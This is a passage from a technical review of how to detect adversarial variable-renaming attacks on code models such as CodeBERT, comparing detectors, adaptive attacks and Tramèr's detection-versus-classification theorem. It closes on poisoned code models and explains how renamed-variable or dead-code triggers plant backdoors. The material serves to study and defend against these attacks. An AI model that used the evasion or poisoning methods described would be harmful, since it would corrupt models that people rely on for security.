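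Bahat and colleagues compared the scores on 5,000 images. They report "fairly good separation" between adversarial examples and natural errors, and even better separation between adversarial examples and correct images. Natural errors were harder to tell from correct images, so to detect them they added a small trained network that uses several transformations at once.

The attack's images are probably fragile because the attack tunes many pixels to work together in one exact arrangement, which flipping the image disturbs. A photograph that is confusing for ordinary reasons stays confusing when flipped. The test uses only the model's outputs, so it doesn't show where inside the model the difference arises.

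### Error alarms and attack alarms

A detector that flags any wrong answer is useful for some purposes and nearly useless for others. Suppose one flags 90% of CodeBERT's wrong answers, whatever their cause, and never flags a right one. An attacker then hides 100 adversarial examples among the ordinary test programs.

| Task | Natural errors | Natural errors flagged | Adversarial examples flagged | Share of alarms caused by attacks |
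|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | 990 | 891 | 90 | 9% |
| Clone detection | 121 | 109 | 90 | 45% |

The detector would be very useful for sending doubtful answers to a human reviewer. But in vulnerability detection, using it to block attackers' accounts would mostly block innocent users, because it also raises alarms when the model gets an input wrong without an attack, even though it never does so over a correct answer.

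### Repairing mistakes by renaming again

*On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising* (Tian, Chen and Zhang, 2023) comes closest to a side-by-side comparison on code. It presents CodeDenoise, a tool for correcting natural errors without retraining the model.

In their example, a version of CodeBERT labels a bubble sort as a selection sort. One of the program's six original names, `a1_selection`, misleads the model much as an adversarial name would. Changing it to `count` corrects the answer, but replacing any of the other five names does not.

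CodeDenoise works in three steps:

1. Make as many copies of the program as it has names, and rename one random name in each copy. If the most common answer for the copies differs from the answer for the program itself, treat that answer as suspect.
2. Rank the names in a suspect program by their attention weights, averaged over all layers.
3. Hide the top-ranked name and let a separate CodeBERT model suggest a replacement. That model has learned from programs that the classifier gets right. Continue down the ranking until the answer changes.

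Across 18 fine-tuned models, CodeDenoise corrected an average of 21.91% of the errors the models made without an attack and made 0.09% of correct answers wrong. Its best result, 40.91%, represents 9 of 22 errors in a test set of only 132 programs.

When Tian and colleagues picked names at random instead of by attention, the tool corrected only 14.65% of the errors and changed 3.79 names per program instead of 1.58. Attention therefore gives some indication of which name caused the error, even without an original program for comparison. Step 1, which flags suspect answers, uses only the model's outputs.

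In a preliminary study, Tian and colleagues also ran CodeDenoise on adversarial examples from ALERT, using three defect-prediction models. Step 1 flagged 90.59% of them, and the tool corrected 56.17%. On the same task, it corrected 21.12% of natural errors, or 40.67% when the researchers specified which answers were wrong.

These figures allow a fairer comparison of how often step 1 flags natural errors and adversarial examples. CodeDenoise corrects an error only if step 1 flags it and the later steps can repair it. The later steps can repair 40.67% of natural errors, and CodeDenoise corrects 21.12%, so step 1 must flag about 52% of the repairable ones. Step 1 misses 9.41% of adversarial examples, so it flags at least 86% of the repairable ones, even if every example it missed was repairable.

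The same calculation works for correct answers. Without step 1, CodeDenoise spoiled 13.32% of them, and with it about 0.28%.

| Kind of input | Answers the later steps can change | Answers the full tool changes | Flagged by step 1, among those that can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct originals | 13.32% | 0.28% | About 2% |
| Natural errors | 40.67% | 21.12% | About 52% |
| Adversarial examples | 56.17% to 65.58% | 56.17% | At least 86% |

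("Change" means to spoil a correct answer or to correct a wrong one. The last column is approximate, because it divides averages over three models.)

A random rename changes the model's prediction more often on adversarial examples than on natural errors, and far more often on natural errors than on correct answers. Bahat and colleagues found the same order when they flipped images. But the difference between adversarial examples and natural errors might have little to do with attacks as such. Renaming can in principle repair every adversarial example, because renaming created it, whereas a natural error may come from the structure of the code and remain whatever names are chosen.

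Adversarial examples may also lie closer to the model's decision boundary. ALERT stops as soon as the model's answer changes, so one more rename could easily change it back. This is probably only part of the explanation, because many successful attacks go well past the boundary. Sun and colleagues report an average fall in confidence for successful renames that is large enough to take a confidence of 0.90 down to 0.20.

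Fragility is also more useful to a defender than the model's confidence. Tian and colleagues replaced step 1 with a standard measure of uncertainty, $1 - \sum_c p(c)^2$, which is 0 when the model assigns all the probability to one class. The tool then corrected 16.91% of natural errors instead of 21.91%, and made 0.52% of correct answers wrong instead of 0.09%.

The researchers could also test the attention ranking in step 2 with little extra work. They know which names the attacker replaced in each adversarial example, so they could check how often attention ranks one of those names first.

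Later tools also look for inputs that a model is likely to mishandle, regardless of their origin. *CodeImprove Program Adaptation for Deep Code Models* (2025) first checks whether a program is "out-of-scope", or beyond what the model can handle, and then adapts it. *On-the-Fly Input Adaptation for Reliable Code Intelligence* (2026) proposes running slightly altered copies of the model on the same program and treating disagreement among them as a sign of error. An unusual name could make a program out-of-scope whether an attacker or an ordinary programmer chose it.

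### Reading correctness from hidden states

Hidden states also contain information about whether code written by a language model is correct. Writing an incorrect program is a different kind of mistake from predicting the wrong label, but work on generated code shows how well an error signal transfers from one setting to another.

Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, had three models write ten solutions to each of a set of programming tasks. They trained probes on the hidden states from one benchmark (MBPP) and tested them on another (HumanEval). The best place to read the signal depended on the model:

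| Model | Most informative token | Effect of depth |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder | The last token | Little difference between layers |
| Magicoder | The last token | Better in later layers |
| Code Llama | The last token of the code itself | Best in the middle and final layers |

In Magicoder, the last token's F1-score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.69 at the final layer, 40% higher than at the first. Vu and colleagues therefore built AutoProbe, which learns how much weight to give each sampled layer and token. It assessed the security of generated code up to 18% more accurately than the best earlier method that reads a model's internal values.

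A study from August 2026 is less encouraging. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for a single direction in hidden-state space that points from incorrect programs to correct ones. One way to find it is to subtract the average hidden state of incorrect programs from that of correct programs:

$$v = \bar{a}_{+} - \bar{a}_{-}$$

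A new program's score is then how far its hidden state extends along $v$. Earlier work used such a direction to pick the correct program out of four candidates. Its best accuracy ranged from 41% to 63% depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 25% for guessing.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried 576 combinations of method, prompt, token position, data and model, and none was best everywhere. The same way of computing the direction worked best on both benchmarks, but the best prompt, token position and model differed between them.

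They also suspected that the direction reflected irrelevant differences, since two programs written independently differ in names and style as well as in correctness. So they built pairs by taking a correct program and adding one small fault, such as changing `==` to `!=`. Unlike the mutations in a renaming attack, these edits change what the program does. On the BigCodeBench benchmark, a direction computed from such pairs separated the correct programs from the faulty ones with high accuracy, but that accuracy did not carry over to ranking the benchmark's own candidate solutions.

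The pairs in Sun and colleagues' study are also nearly identical. Ribeiro and colleagues' result suggests that a signal found in such pairs can fail on programs that differ in all the usual ways, as natural errors and adversarial examples do.

### An experiment with four groups

A direct test would compare four kinds of program inside the same model:

| | The model is right | The model is wrong |
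|---|---|---|
| Nobody edited the program | Correct original | Natural error |
| An attacker renamed something | Failed mutation | Adversarial example |

Vulnerability detection is a good task to start with because it provides plenty of mistakes. CodeBERT makes 990 natural errors on this task, and ALERT's usual success rate on it would give roughly 890 adversarial examples. All four groups should come from the test set, since the model may treat programs it saw in training differently.

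The researchers would then match the groups for length, predicted label and the model's confidence in that label. Otherwise, a probe could tell the groups apart by length, because new names often split into more tokens. It could also detect inputs on which the model nearly chose another label, as may have happened in *AdvCheck*.

When right and wrong answers are matched by predicted label, they differ in the code's true class. Among functions the model labels safe, the correctly labeled ones are safe and the mislabeled ones are vulnerable, so a difference between the two groups could come from the true class instead of the error. Repeating the comparison on functions labeled vulnerable can separate these explanations. The mislabeled functions there are safe, so a difference due to true class changes sign, while a difference due to error does not. Adversarial examples and natural errors with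 the same predicted label also share a true class, so this problem does not affect the comparison between them.

At each layer, the researchers would compute some signal $s$ from the attention weights or hidden states of a single program, and average it within each group. These (invented) results illustrate the possibilities:

| Correct original | Failed mutation | Natural error | Adversarial example | What the signal responds to |
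|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Wrong answers |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Renaming |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Wrong answers and renaming, separately |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Successful attacks |

In the third row, adversarial examples have the highest signal although nothing about it is specific to a successful attack. The order that CodeDenoise's figures suggest, with correct originals lowest and adversarial examples highest, fits this row as well as it fits a signal with an attack-specific part. The following quantity separates the two cases:

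$$I = (s_{\text{adversarial}} - s_{\text{failed}}) - (s_{\text{natural}} - s_{\text{original}})$$

$I$ is 0 in the first three rows and 1 in the last. If $I$ were clearly above zero after matching, that would be evidence of a signal specific to successful attacks. A signal like the one in the second row could help a defender who also wants to catch failed attempts, but it might respond to harmless variable renaming too.

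Another check against a misleading success is to train a classifier on only the names in the program and the model's output probabilities. If it separates adversarial examples from natural errors as well as a probe on the hidden states does, the defender gains nothing by looking inside the model. This result is most likely for a probe on the first layer, where the hidden states still reflect little more than the names.

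A second check is to train the probe on ALERT and WIR-Random and test it on RNNS, which chooses names differently. A probe that works only on the attacks it was trained on has probably learned which names those attacks tend to use.

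## Detecting adversarial code when the original is unknown

AlignRate and AdvSel both measure how far a mutation has moved from the original program. Attackers and testers have the original, but a defender usually receives a single program, with no indication of whether someone edited it or what it looked like before.

The defender can't work this out from the program either. If a function has five local variables, and each could have been renamed from any of 10,000 other names, 50,000 possible originals differ from it by one name, whether or not anyone edited it.

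The defender can sometimes find the original. When a contributor edits a file in a shared repository, the repository still holds the old version, but then a plain text comparison reveals the rename and attention weights are unnecessary. Attacks such as ALERT can also expose the original, because the attacker first checks that the model classifies it correctly and then sends the model hundreds of near-identical programs. If the attacker does this on the defender's own service, the defender can look for these queries in the logs. But an attacker with a copy of the model can search in private and submit only the result.

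In all other cases, the defender doesn't have the original. The defender can learn what normal programs look like and flag unusual ones, train a detector on known attacks, or build a substitute for the original and compare the program being checked with it.

### Hit rates, false alarms and rare attacks

Most detectors score each input and flag it if the score exceeds a cut-off. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial examples that a detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal inputs that it flags. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates.

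Suppose a detector gives three adversarial examples the scores 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and four normal programs the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. A cut-off of 0.35 catches all three attacks and wrongly flags one normal program, so the TPR is 100% and the FPR is 25%. A cut-off of 0.7 gives a TPR of 33% and an FPR of 0%. Plotting the TPR against the FPR for every possible cut-off gives the ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUROC, often shortened to AUC. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. Here that happens in 10 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

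A detector can have a high AUROC and still raise too many false alarms to be useful. If 5% of normal programs score higher than every attack and the other 95% score lower, the AUROC is 0.95. But the defender can't catch any attack without also flagging that 5% of normal programs.

A false positive rate of 5% is a serious problem when attacks are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks. Among 100,000 inputs there are 100 attacks, of which it catches 90. There are also 99,900 normal inputs, of which it flags 4,995. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are real, or 1.8%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs are attacks,

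$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%. A rate that low is hard even to verify. It would produce only two or three false alarms on the 2,732 functions in the vulnerability test set, too few to tell 0.09% from 0.2% with any confidence. The normal inputs in such a check should also include natural errors, since those are likely to cause many of the false alarms.

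### Names that do not fit

An early defence for code models looked for variable names that seemed out of place. Yefet, Alon and Yahav tested it in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, alongside DAMP, their own renaming attack. Their main target was code2vec, an older network that represents a Java method as a set of paths through its syntax tree and predicts the method's name. Unlike CodeBERT, code2vec is not a transformer and has no self-attention layers.

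DAMP uses gradients to choose new variable names. In one example, code2vec correctly predicts the name `sort` for a sorting method, but predicts `contains` after DAMP renames the variable `array` to `ttypes`. A programmer would be unlikely to call an array of numbers `ttypes`, and the defence relies on the new name being out of place in this way.

Code2vec stores a learned vector for every name. For each variable $z$ in a method, the defence measures how far its vector lies from the average of the other names and literals:

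$$D(z) = \Big\lVert u_z - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s \neq z} u_s \Big\rVert$$

Here $u_z$ is the vector of $z$, $s$ runs over the other names and literals, and $n$ is the number of names and literals, including $z$. The defence picks the variable with the largest distance. If that distance exceeds 2.7, it replaces the variable with the placeholder "UNK" and passes the code to the model. In an invented example, the average is (0.4, 0.4), the vector of `array` is (1.4, 1.4) and that of `ttypes` is (3.4, 4.4). The distance is 1.4 for `array` and 5 for `ttypes`, so the defence replaces `ttypes` and leaves `array` unchanged.

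Yefet and colleagues measured robustness as the share of correct predictions that the attack failed to change. They compared the outlier test with several alternatives:

| Defence | F1 without an attack | Robustness to renaming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.0% |
| Outlier test | 97.92 | 74.35% |
| Training on adversarial examples | 94.98 | 68.80% |
| Hiding all variable names | 79.98 | 100% |
| Hiding all variable names, with retraining | 90.40 | 100% |

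The undefended model has a perfect F1 because the test includes only methods it got right. This exaggerates how much the other defences reduce F1, since the test leaves out any method that they get right and the undefended model gets wrong.

The outlier test works well for such a simple method. Its false alarms do little harm because it hides one name instead of rejecting the program, and the model can often still make the right prediction. But its success depends on which prediction the attacker is trying to force. The test raised robustness against DAMP from 10.39% to 99.98% when the target was `mergeFrom`, but only from 55.65% to 60.27% when it was `load`, perhaps because names that suggest loading look ordinary in most methods.

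The outlier test protects the model against a few adversarial inputs but lowers its F1 by two points on ordinary ones. If F1 is treated as the share of correct answers, attacks must make up about 3% of inputs before the test prevents more mistakes than it causes. With one attack per 1,000 inputs, it causes about 30 mistakes on ordinary inputs for every successful attack it prevents. That could be acceptable for a vulnerability detector if attackers use renaming to hide serious flaws, but probably not for a tool that suggests method names.

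The outlier test would probably work less well against ALERT, which tends to avoid names the test can detect because it picks ones that fit the context and have vectors close to the original name's. In a user study by Yang and colleagues, people found ALERT's programs natural but consistently judged programs from an older attack, which picks names at random, to be unnatural.

### Detectors trained on known attacks

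A defender can also generate attacks and train a classifier to recognise them. Huang's master's thesis, *Natural Attack and Defense for Pre-trained Models of Code Analysis* (National Chengchi University, 2024), did this for ALERT attacks on CodeBERT. It used traces of the software that runs the model rather than attention weights. While CodeBERT processed a program, a tracing tool recorded which functions the software called, how often, what they returned and how long they took. A neural network then learned to tell attacked programs from unattacked ones.

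Huang tried two attributes from the traces on normal code, malicious code and a mixture of both:

| Code | First attribute | Second attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 62% | 72.2% |
| Malicious | 70% | 89.1% |
| Mixed | 69.3% | 71.6% |

The best result, 89.1%, applies only to malicious code. The second attribute does slightly worse on mixed code than on normal code alone. An attack may therefore leave different traces in different kinds of code, which would be a problem for a defender who doesn't know in advance whether a program is malicious.

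Accuracy also doesn't determine how many false alarms a detector raises. If half of the test programs were attacked, an accuracy of 89.1% could mean that the detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 11.8% of unattacked programs, or that it catches 80% and flags 1.8%. If one in 1,000 inputs were an attack, 0.8% of the alarms would be correct in the first case and 4.3% in the second.

The traces might also reflect little more than program length. A transformer performs the same sequence of operations on any two inputs of the same length, so call counts and running times should reveal little except how many tokens a program has. New names often split into more tokens, which could be enough to produce moderate accuracy. Return values can contain much more, including hidden states. Comparing the results with those of a classifier trained only on program length would show how much of the accuracy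 comes from the model's internal values.

Work on ordinary text provides a more detailed test. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, built a detector for transformers that classify reviews by sentiment and news by topic. It combines training on known attacks with a kind of substitute reference, because it compares each text with copies of itself in which one word is hidden. It works as follows:

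1. Run the text through the model and average the hidden states of the last layer into one vector, $e$.
2. Rank the words by importance and take the top 20.
3. Hide one of these words at a time and compute the new average vector, $\tilde{e}_k$.
4. Record how much the vector turned, $s_k = 1 - \cos(e, \tilde{e}_k)$.
5. Give the importance scores and the values of $s_k$, in the order of the text, to a small neural network that decides whether the text is adversarial.

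The average $s_k$ was about 0.028 for adversarial texts and 0.014 for normal ones. Tuck and Verma interpret this as a sign that altered words are unusually sensitive. However, the ratio between the two averages was 1.93 when words were chosen using gradients and 1.88 when they were chosen at random, so most of the instability seems to belong to the whole text, not specifically to the words the attacker changed.

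The ranking still matters a great deal for detection. Tuck and Verma compared random choice with three rankings, which use attention rollout (tracking attention through all the layers), gradients, and attention weights multiplied by their gradients. The table shows the detector's average accuracy over three datasets and two models, including RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as CodeBERT.

| Attack | Random | Attention | Attention × gradient | Gradient |
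|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack (replaces words to fit the context) | 71% | 73% | 80% | 83% |
| TextFooler (replaces words with synonyms) | 78% | 79% | 85% | 89% |
| DeepWordBug (misspells words) | 83% | 85% | 89% | 93% |

Attention is only one or two points better than random choice, while gradients are ten to twelve points better. To see why, Tuck and Verma checked how well each ranking finds the words that the attacker changed. When an attack had changed up to six words, the gradient ranking placed more than 80% of them in its top 20. The attention ranking got much worse as more words were changed, and found fewer than 40% of the changed words in the most heavily altered texts.

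This is probably because an attacker picks words because changing them affects the prediction, and gradients measure that influence more directly than attention does. For the two attacks that replace words, rankings that were better at finding the changed words also led to better detection (rank correlations of 0.66 and 0.52). There was no such relationship for misspellings.

Renaming a variable is more like replacing a word than misspelling one, so the result gives some reason to prefer gradients for code too. Attention may still be useful, though. When Tian and colleagues used it to find misleading variable names, their repair tool did clearly better than with random names, although they used a different attention score and worked on natural errors. GPS would also need a change for code, because a renamed variable usually appears several times and hiding one occurrence would leave the misleading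 name everywhere else.

A detector trained on known attacks may fail on a different one. A GPS detector trained on TextFooler transferred well to DeepWordBug, with an F1 of 0.915, but one trained on DeepWordBug scored only 0.649 on BERT-Attack. If half of the test texts are adversarial, flagging every text gives an F1 of 0.667. The second detector had learned to recognise DeepWordBug's misspellings, which didn't help it detect BERT-Attack's word substitutions.

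### Comparing an image with its own reconstruction

Comparing an input with a substitute for the unknown original can make a detector much less dependent on known attacks. The clearest example comes from image models. *ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024) compares the attention a model gives an image with the attention it gives a reconstruction of the same image.

The reconstruction comes from a masked autoencoder, a network trained on clean images to fill in missing parts. ViTGuard hides a random half of the image's patches, and the autoencoder predicts them from the rest. (Against attacks that alter only a few patches, ViTGuard repeats this to replace the whole image.) Reconstruction changes an ordinary image little, but in an adversarial image it removes the attacker's changes from the hidden patches, because the autoencoder fills these with ordinary content.

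ViTGuard then runs both images through the classifier and computes attention rollout, one of the methods in the GPS comparison. If $W_l$ is the table of attention weights in layer $l$ and $I$ is the identity matrix, then

$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad \tilde{A}_l = A_l\,\tilde{A}_{l-1}$$

The identity matrix accounts for each token also carrying its own vector forward. Multiplying the layers' matrices together includes indirect routes, in which one token affects another through a third. For example, an image might have only a classification token and one patch. If, in each of two layers, the classification token gives 80% of its attention to the patch and the patch gives 60% to the classification token, the rollout weight on the patch is 0.4 after the first layer and 0.52 after the second.

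ViTGuard keeps only the row for the classification token, since the model bases its answer on that token. If $a_l(x)$ is this row for the image $x$ and $x'$ is the reconstruction, the score is

$$d(x, x') = \lVert a_l(x) - a_l(x') \rVert_2$$

A large distance triggers an alarm. A second detector applies the same test to the hidden state of the classification token. Sun, Nwodo and colleagues tested both detectors against nine attacks on three datasets, using two versions of the classifier. The attention detector reached an AUROC between 0.85 and 1.00, and the hidden-state detector between 0.75 and 1.00. The results cover only attacked images that fooled the classifier.

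Another experiment used the same autoencoder and varied only what was compared, making it a rare direct test of whether internal signals improve detection. The table shows the AUROC for each comparison on one dataset, with the better of two settings reported in the output column.

| Attack | Pixels | Model's output | Attention | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (follows gradients in small steps) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
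| CW (looks for the smallest change that works) | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Patch-Fool (alters a few patches to misdirect attention) | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| SGM (built on a different type of model) | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| TR (built on a similar model) | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

For images, the attention and hidden-state detectors each outperform the detector based on the model's output against four of the five attacks, so looking inside the model clearly helps. But the advantage of attention depends on the model's design. On CaiT, a variant in which the classification token enters only in the later layers, the attention detector's AUROC fell to between 0.69 and 0.79, while the hidden-state detector's stayed above 0.90.

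Sun, Nwodo and colleagues also found that no layer was best against every attack. CW was easiest to detect in the early layers, and SGM in layers 2 to 10. They chose a layer for each dataset by testing on FGSM, a simple, well-known attack, and picked the last layer for two datasets and the second layer for the third. So although the autoencoder is trained without attack examples, choosing the detector's layer still requires an attack.

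### A proposal for code: standardised names

When the original code is unknown, a defender could approximate it by renaming the local variables in every incoming program to `v1`, `v2`, `v3` and so on, in order of appearance. The defender would then run both versions through the model, match their words by position in the syntax tree, and measure how much the attention differs. This is an untested proposal.

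The attraction is that the original and every renamed version of it have the same standardised form. Take the function in which `buffer` became `queue`. Both versions turn into

```c
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *v1)
{
    return v1->offset == 0;
}
```

The defender therefore gets the same reference that the original would have produced, without having it. An image autoencoder can't guarantee this because its reconstruction depends on pixels the attacker may have changed.

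ViTGuard works because a clean image hardly changes when the autoencoder reconstructs it. Standardising a clean program, however, replaces every variable name. Code models rely on these names, so the replacement could change a model's attention substantially even without an attack.

Let $x$ be the original, $x'$ the adversarial example and $r$ their shared standardised form, and let $a$ stand for the attention scores. By the triangle inequality,

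$$\big|\,\lVert a(x') - a(r)\rVert - \lVert a(x) - a(r)\rVert\,\big| \le \lVert a(x') - a(x)\rVert$$

The attack can therefore change the defender's measured distance from the standardised form by no more than it changes the attention, and possibly by much less. Suppose the original is 0.8 from the standardised form and the attack moves the attention by 0.3. The adversarial example is then between 0.5 and 1.1 from the standardised form. If the distances for ordinary programs range from 0.4 to 1.2, any cut-off that catches the example will also flag some ordinary programs. The attack could even move the program closer to the standardised form, which would make it look safer than the original.

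Instead of using `v1` and `v2`, the defender could get a closer reference by asking a code model to predict plausible names, and could hide half of the variables at a time to follow ViTGuard more closely. An ordinary program should then change less, because the predicted names would often resemble the real ones. But ALERT gets its new names from a model of the same kind, so the defender's model might predict the names the attacker chose. Different versions of a program could also lead to different predictions, so they might no longer share a reference.

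A test of either version should include a simpler detector that ignores attention and flags any input whose predicted class changes after renaming. The first step of CodeDenoise, the repair tool by Tian and colleagues, does something similar with random renames, and it flagged about nine in ten of ALERT's adversarial examples. Attention would have to do better than that to be worth using. The test should also cover several layers, because the attention scores in layer 1 mostly reflect the names themselves, which both the attack and the standardisation change.

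### Attackers who know about the detector

Most of these results come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. A real attacker may know about the detector, or may suspect it and adapt after a few rejected attempts. The attack must then change the model's answer while keeping the detector's score below the cut-off. A search like ALERT's could do this just by discarding candidate names that trigger an alarm.

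An attacker needs only one rename that both fools the model and evades the detector. Suppose a program has 20 different renames that fool the model, and the detector catches each with a probability of 90%. If the detections were independent, at least one rename would evade the detector with a probability of $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. They wouldn't be independent in practice, because similar names tend to get similar scores, but the AdvSel experiments with random selection suggest that many programs do have several names that fool the model.

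A defender needs to test a detector against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how the detector works and tries to evade it. A high detection rate against fixed attacks shows only that the detector catches most of those attacks, which were not designed to evade it. Many published detectors have failed against adaptive attacks.

The detectors described above meet this standard to different degrees. Yefet and colleagues assumed that the attacker could see the model but not the defence. Tuck and Verma report no adaptive attack in their conference paper. Sun, Nwodo and colleagues built one against ViTGuard by adding the distances in attention and hidden states to the quantity that the CW attack minimises. The attacker knew everything about the classifier, the autoencoder and the detectors. The fooling rate is the share of attacked images that fool the classifier and escape both of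 ViTGuard's detectors.

| Dataset | No detector | Detectors with 1% false alarms | Detectors with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 55.8% | 24.3% | 6.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 42.4% | 11.6% | 5.6% |

Having to avoid the detectors makes the attack harder. The ordinary CW attack fools the classifier on almost every image, while the adaptive version fools it on only about half, even before any detection. Sun, Nwodo and colleagues conclude that the adaptive attack fails to compromise ViTGuard. But on CIFAR-100, with a 1% false alarm rate, the adaptive attack fools the classifier on 55.8% of images and both fools it and escapes detection on 24.3%, so about 44% of the images that fool the classifier go undetected. A 1% false alarm rate is also too high for a defender who faces one attack per 1,000 inputs, and the 5% setting is worse. A better adaptive attack might succeed more often,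 so these fooling rates are a lower limit on what an informed attacker could achieve.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Detecting an attack is closer in difficulty to resisting one than it seems. A detector only has to notice that something is wrong and doesn't need to know the right answer, but Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that if a detector is robust against changes up to some size $\epsilon$, we can use it to build a classifier that is robust up to $\epsilon/2$.

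The proof works for any measure of distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. For renaming, a suitable measure is the number of variables whose names differ. Suppose a detector is robust against two renames. This means that it accepts every original and labels it correctly, and that for any version with up to two renamed variables it either gives the right label or raises an alarm. The following procedure then gives the right label for any program with one renamed variable, without knowing which variable that is:

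1. Run the detector on the program. If there is no alarm, use its label.
2. If there is an alarm, try every program that differs from this one by a single rename until the detector accepts one. Use that program's label.

Step 2 always finds a program that the detector accepts, because the original is one rename from the input and the detector accepts it. Step 2 may find a different program first, but that program is also one rename from the input, so it is at most two renames from the original. The detector is robust at that distance, so if it accepts the program, the label must be right.

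Error-correcting codes use the same idea. A code that can detect up to a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many, because the nearest valid message must be the one that was sent.

The resulting classifier is far too slow to be practical. With 10 variables and 50,000 possible names, step 2 could take 500,000 detector runs to undo one rename, and more than 100 billion to undo two. For images, the search is a hard optimisation problem. But Tramèr argues that the result is still informative, because the construction needs no extra training data. Researchers don't know how to make image classifiers more robust by spending more computation on each input, and the evidence suggests that the main obstacle is a lack of data. A claim of very good detection should therefore be as surprising as a claim of very good robust classification.

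Tramèr applied this check to 14 published image detectors. To calculate each detector's robust accuracy, he started from 100% and subtracted the classifier's ordinary error rate, the false positive rate and the share of attacks missed. For example, one detector had a 5% error rate and a 20% false positive rate, and it missed 19% of attacks, which leaves 56%. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy against changes half as large. The best classifier then known reached 10%. Twelve of the 14 detectors implied classifiers far better than any that existed, although none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks.

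The pattern is different for mathematical guarantees than for test results. The best certified classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% against changes of a certain size, and the best certified detector had 37% against changes twice as large. These figures are close, as the theorem predicts.

The theorem applies to renaming, but it is weaker there. A detector that is robust to one rename implies a classifier that is robust to half a rename, which amounts to no robustness because a variable is either renamed or not. Detecting attacks that change a single variable, such as DAMP, could therefore be much easier than classifying the attacked code correctly. The theorem matters only for attacks that may rename several variables, such as ALERT.

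Robust classification is also better understood for renaming than for images. A model that never sees variable names is completely robust against renaming, so the only unknown is how much accuracy it loses. In the code2vec experiments, the model retrained without variable names scored 90.4 with or without an attack. The outlier test scored 97.9 without an attack and kept about 74% of the correct predictions under attack. If we treat all of these figures as shares of correct answers, hiding the names is better only when more than about 32% of inputs are attacks. If an informed attacker could evade the outlier test completely, reducing robustness to 6%, that threshold would drop to about 8%.

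These thresholds could be quite different for CodeBERT. Code2vec predicted method names, and variable names are very helpful for that. Whether a function contains a vulnerability depends on what the code does, so a retrained vulnerability detector might lose less accuracy by ignoring names. A defender can also keep the names and train the model to resist attacks. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT on ALERT's adversarial examples and report that its robustness against ALERT rose by 87.59%, but a gain against the attack used in training is weak evidence of robustness to other attacks.

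## Signals of hidden triggers in poisoned code models

An attacker who can tamper with the training data can teach a model to make a particular mistake. Suppose the attacker takes some vulnerable functions from a training set, renames one variable in each to `testo_init`, and labels them safe. A model trained on this data classifies ordinary functions about as well as one trained on the original data, but tends to classify a vulnerable function as safe if it contains `testo_init`. Researchers call the hidden rule a backdoor, the pattern that activates it a trigger, and the altered training examples poisoned. The variable name comes from *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024).

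An adversarial example exploits a model that someone trained honestly. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, call adversarial examples test-time attacks and backdoors training-time attacks. ALERT has to search for new names for every program and often finds none that work. A backdoor needs no search, because the same trigger works on almost any program. If $t$ is the operation that adds the trigger and $r(y)$ is the answer the attacker wants in place of $y$, the attack success rate of a backdoor is

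$$P[F(t(x)) = r(y)]$$

where $F$ is the model.

A program with a trigger can look just like an adversarial example, since both may differ from the original by one variable name. But poisoned training teaches CodeBERT to respond strongly to the trigger `testo_init`, which should have no special effect on a model trained on clean data. This learned response should be easier to detect in the model's internal values than the effect of a name the model never learned to respond to.

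A trigger can also be dead code. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi point out that compilers won't reliably remove it. Even at its highest optimisation level, the widely used compiler Clang can't detect that `sin(x) < -2` is always false, so an attacker can put any code behind that condition.

### Clean and poisoned copies of CodeBERT and CodeT5

Two studies looked for traces of backdoors by comparing clean and poisoned copies of a model. Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2024) examined CodeBERT in *Measuring Impacts of Poisoning on Model Parameters and Neuron Activations*. Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024) examined CodeBERT and CodeT5 in *Measuring Impacts of Poisoning on Model Parameters and Embeddings*. The task was vulnerability detection on functions from FFmpeg and Qemu, and the triggers were variable names.

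| Model | Accuracy when clean | Accuracy when poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, five triggers | 63.10% | 62.30% | 99.22% |
| CodeBERT, six triggers | 63.32% | 60.36% | 99.10% |
| CodeT5, six triggers | 63.95% | 63.10% | 98.12% |

The backdoor is hard to detect from accuracy, which falls by 0.8 to 3 points. A user who never saw the clean model would have no other accuracy figure to compare it with.

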